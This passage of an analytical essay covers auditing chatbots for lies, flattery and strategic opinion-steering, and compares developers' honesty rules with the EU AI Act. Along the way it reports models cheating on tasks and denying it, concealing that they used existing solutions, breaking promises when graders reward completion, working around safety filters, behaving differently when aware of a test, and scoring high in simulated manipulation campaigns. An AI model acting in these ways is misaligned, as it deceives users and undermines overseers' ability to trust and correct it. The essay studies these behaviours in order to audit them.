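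That failure is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a built-in penalty. If a model's penalty for lying depends on how harmful the lie appears, it will vary with the subject, and a small exaggeration about a service charge would look harmless.

MASK is also a poor measure of the distance penalty. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded subjective and widely debated questions, which include nearly everything that opinion models are about. The test counts small and large misstatements equally, so its lie rate is closer to a count of lies than to a squared distance. An auditor could measure distance for numerical facts, but to measure it for political opinions, they would first have to show that the audited model has a stable view.

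The test also excludes omissions. Anthropic measures one kind of omission separately by giving models coding tasks whose solutions are already somewhere in the files. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time.

Asking a model whether it has lied is an unreliable way to detect lying. Ren and colleagues found that models could often identify their own lies afterwards. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

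An alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic uses a tool that translates this activity into words, and had an AI investigator search for differences between the activity and the model's output. In some conversations, the activity appeared to represent a caveat as important, but the output omitted it. This method could eventually provide the evidence of belief that the distance penalty needs. For now, it requires access to the model's internals, and the translations may be wrong.

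### One question from many users

An auditor can test whether a chatbot tells different people different things, without knowing what it believes, by having simulated users state different opinions and then ask the same question. The answers are hard to interpret, because a chatbot that flatters its users also changes its answer to suit them.

The next table shows what four kinds of chatbot would report if their own view, and any target they had, were 0. The flattering one reports a view halfway between its own and the user's. The third overstates with κ = 1, and the fourth leads listeners who ignore anything more than 0.2 away from their own opinion.

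| User's opinion | Honest | Flattering | Overstating | Leading in small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | -0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | -0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| -0.4 | 0 | -0.20 | 0.4 | -0.2 |

Overstatement is easy to recognise, because the chatbot's answers move in the opposite direction to the user's opinion. Leading in small steps looks like flattery. A strategic chatbot and a flattering one give identical answers to users at 0.4 and -0.4, but different answers to a user at 0.1. The strategic chatbot's answer is meant to move that user past the target, while the flattering chatbot's answer stays on the user's side. Since an auditor won't know the target in advance, they need to simulate users with closely spaced opinions across the whole scale. They also need to ask each question several times, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance.

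Published audits come close to this design but leave out the crucial comparison, between the answers that users with different opinions get to the same question. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for help from opposing sides, and a Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without an operator's instructions, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. This test would expose a model that argues better for one side, as the audit of Grok's explanations did, but not one that changes its answers depending on the user's opinions.

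Anthropic tests for flattery in a separate audit, in which AI investigators run about 4,100 investigations of each model. Sycophancy here means unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and Mythos 5.1 showed less of it than earlier models. A chatbot that leads users in small steps might still score well, since it never agrees with them completely. The audit also measures consistency across repeated runs of similar scenarios, but not across users who disagree.

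Studies of real users can show which way a chatbot moves opinions, even when its individual answers look harmless. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots. A quarter were assigned to discuss travel, and the rest discussed a set of policy proposals. The chatbots had no instruction to persuade. Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in opinion on 65 proposals with results from deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens study balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups.

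The chatbots tended to move people in the same direction as the polls had. Participants who had talked about travel showed no such relationship. This is mildly reassuring about the direction of influence, but a chatbot could move people the same way as a fair discussion would while misleading them about its own view. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results don't imply similar methods.

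The spread of opinions is another clue, because an agent with one target for everybody should bring listeners' opinions closer together if they take every opinion into account. In *DeliberationBench*, the spread grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas deliberation had reduced it by 0.13. That fits flattery better than a common target, but the increase was not clearly different from the control group's, so it is weak evidence of either.

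### Versions, firmness and the number of lies

To check whether a chatbot's position changes over time, an auditor needs dated answers to a fixed set of questions. Published scores are a poor substitute because developers often revise their tests. Anthropic warns that its results for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because of such updates. To compare two versions, an auditor has to run the same test on both, which becomes impossible when the developer withdraws the older version.

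The model version can change during a conversation. When safety filters block Claude Fable 5.1, some requests go to an earlier Claude model. A user might then see a change of position that isn't strategic, so an audit should record which model gave each answer.

An obvious way to apply the penalty for changing opinion differently from a listener is to measure how far the chatbot changes its position when users argue with it. But a chatbot that changes little may be manipulative or may simply be right. Chatbots already abandoned correct answers under pressure in the climate tests, and a developer who penalised firmness would make them even quicker to do so.

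Counting how many people a chatbot deceives requires access to real conversations. Developers already monitor real use to count other kinds of misconduct. For example, when Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. A similar count of false factual claims seems feasible, although the detector would have to be very accurate if lies are rare. If one response in 10,000 is a lie and the detector wrongly flags one honest response in 100, about 99 percent of the responses it flags will be honest.

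### What developers' rules ask for

A developer can try to build the penalty into the AI model. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the values that the company trains Claude to have. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. This standard also covers white lies and false impressions created with true statements, so it applies to both a misreported opinion and the paltering that Costello and colleagues observed.

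The rule applies only to sincere statements, so arguments in a persuasive essay or role-play that a user requests don't count as lies. Claude may also decline to give its opinion on a contested topic. A chatbot that withholds its opinion can't misreport it, but it can still influence people through its choice of arguments. The constitution asks for balance on such topics, but balance is harder to check than whether a statement is false.

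The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbade a model to steer users toward its own agenda. By default, it also barred the model from misleading users, but explicit instructions could override this rule. The ban on steering applies to a model with its own target, while the exception for instructions matters more when a chatbot's operator supplies the target.

The developers enforce these rules themselves, through training and testing. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes tests of adherence to the constitution. A bad result may lead to further training or a delayed release, but not to a fine. The moon-landing hoax shows how far a model's behaviour can depart from a written rule when an operator's instructions conflict with it.

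Training may also teach a model to please whoever scores it rather than to be honest. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (钛媒体, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on OpenAI's o3 model. They trained two copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the graders rewarded finished tasks, even when the model lied. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, though it could not complete the task without editing it.

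A late training version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that graders rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent when it had learned that they rewarded honesty. The leaders' supposed preferences evidently mattered much less. In the opinion model's terms, the penalty weight ν depended on what o3 expected graders to reward. A company that publishes a rule against lying but rewards persuasive results in training should therefore expect the rewards to affect its model's behavior more than the rule does.

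Under the constitution, Claude should also behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic has not shown how well this works. In 43 percent of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent of those with Mythos 5.1, an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. Anthropic published little about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it made the model more honest, a test would overstate how strongly a built-in penalty restrains the model in ordinary use.

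Anthropic has a separate safety framework for large-scale manipulation. A model reaches the upper tier if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, including changing people's beliefs over the long term without their awareness. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 in a simulated campaign to discourage voters and 28.5 in one to inflame social divisions. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the targets were simulated. The normally trained model refused both tasks. The framework measures what a model could do for a malicious operator, not how often it misreports in everyday conversations.

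### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, makes some manipulation illegal. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all of the following apply:

- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
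- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An authority has to prove that the chatbot distorted people's decisions, but not that anybody intended it to. This means showing what people would have decided without the chatbot, which usually requires a comparison group. An investigator who arrives after a vote lacks the comparison group that Hewitt and colleagues had in their experiment.

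The law also has no general penalty for lying. Suppose a chatbot tells a member of the cooperative that it favours drastic cuts to the service charge, when its instructions are to keep the charge unchanged. If the member only becomes less keen on a rise, there may be no decision to examine. If the member then votes for no change, the authority would still have to show significant harm, and a slightly lower charge is unlikely to qualify. The misreport would break Anthropic's rule on honesty, but a regulator can't fine a company for that alone. A member might be the first to notice the misreport, by comparing the chatbot's answers with those a neighbour received.
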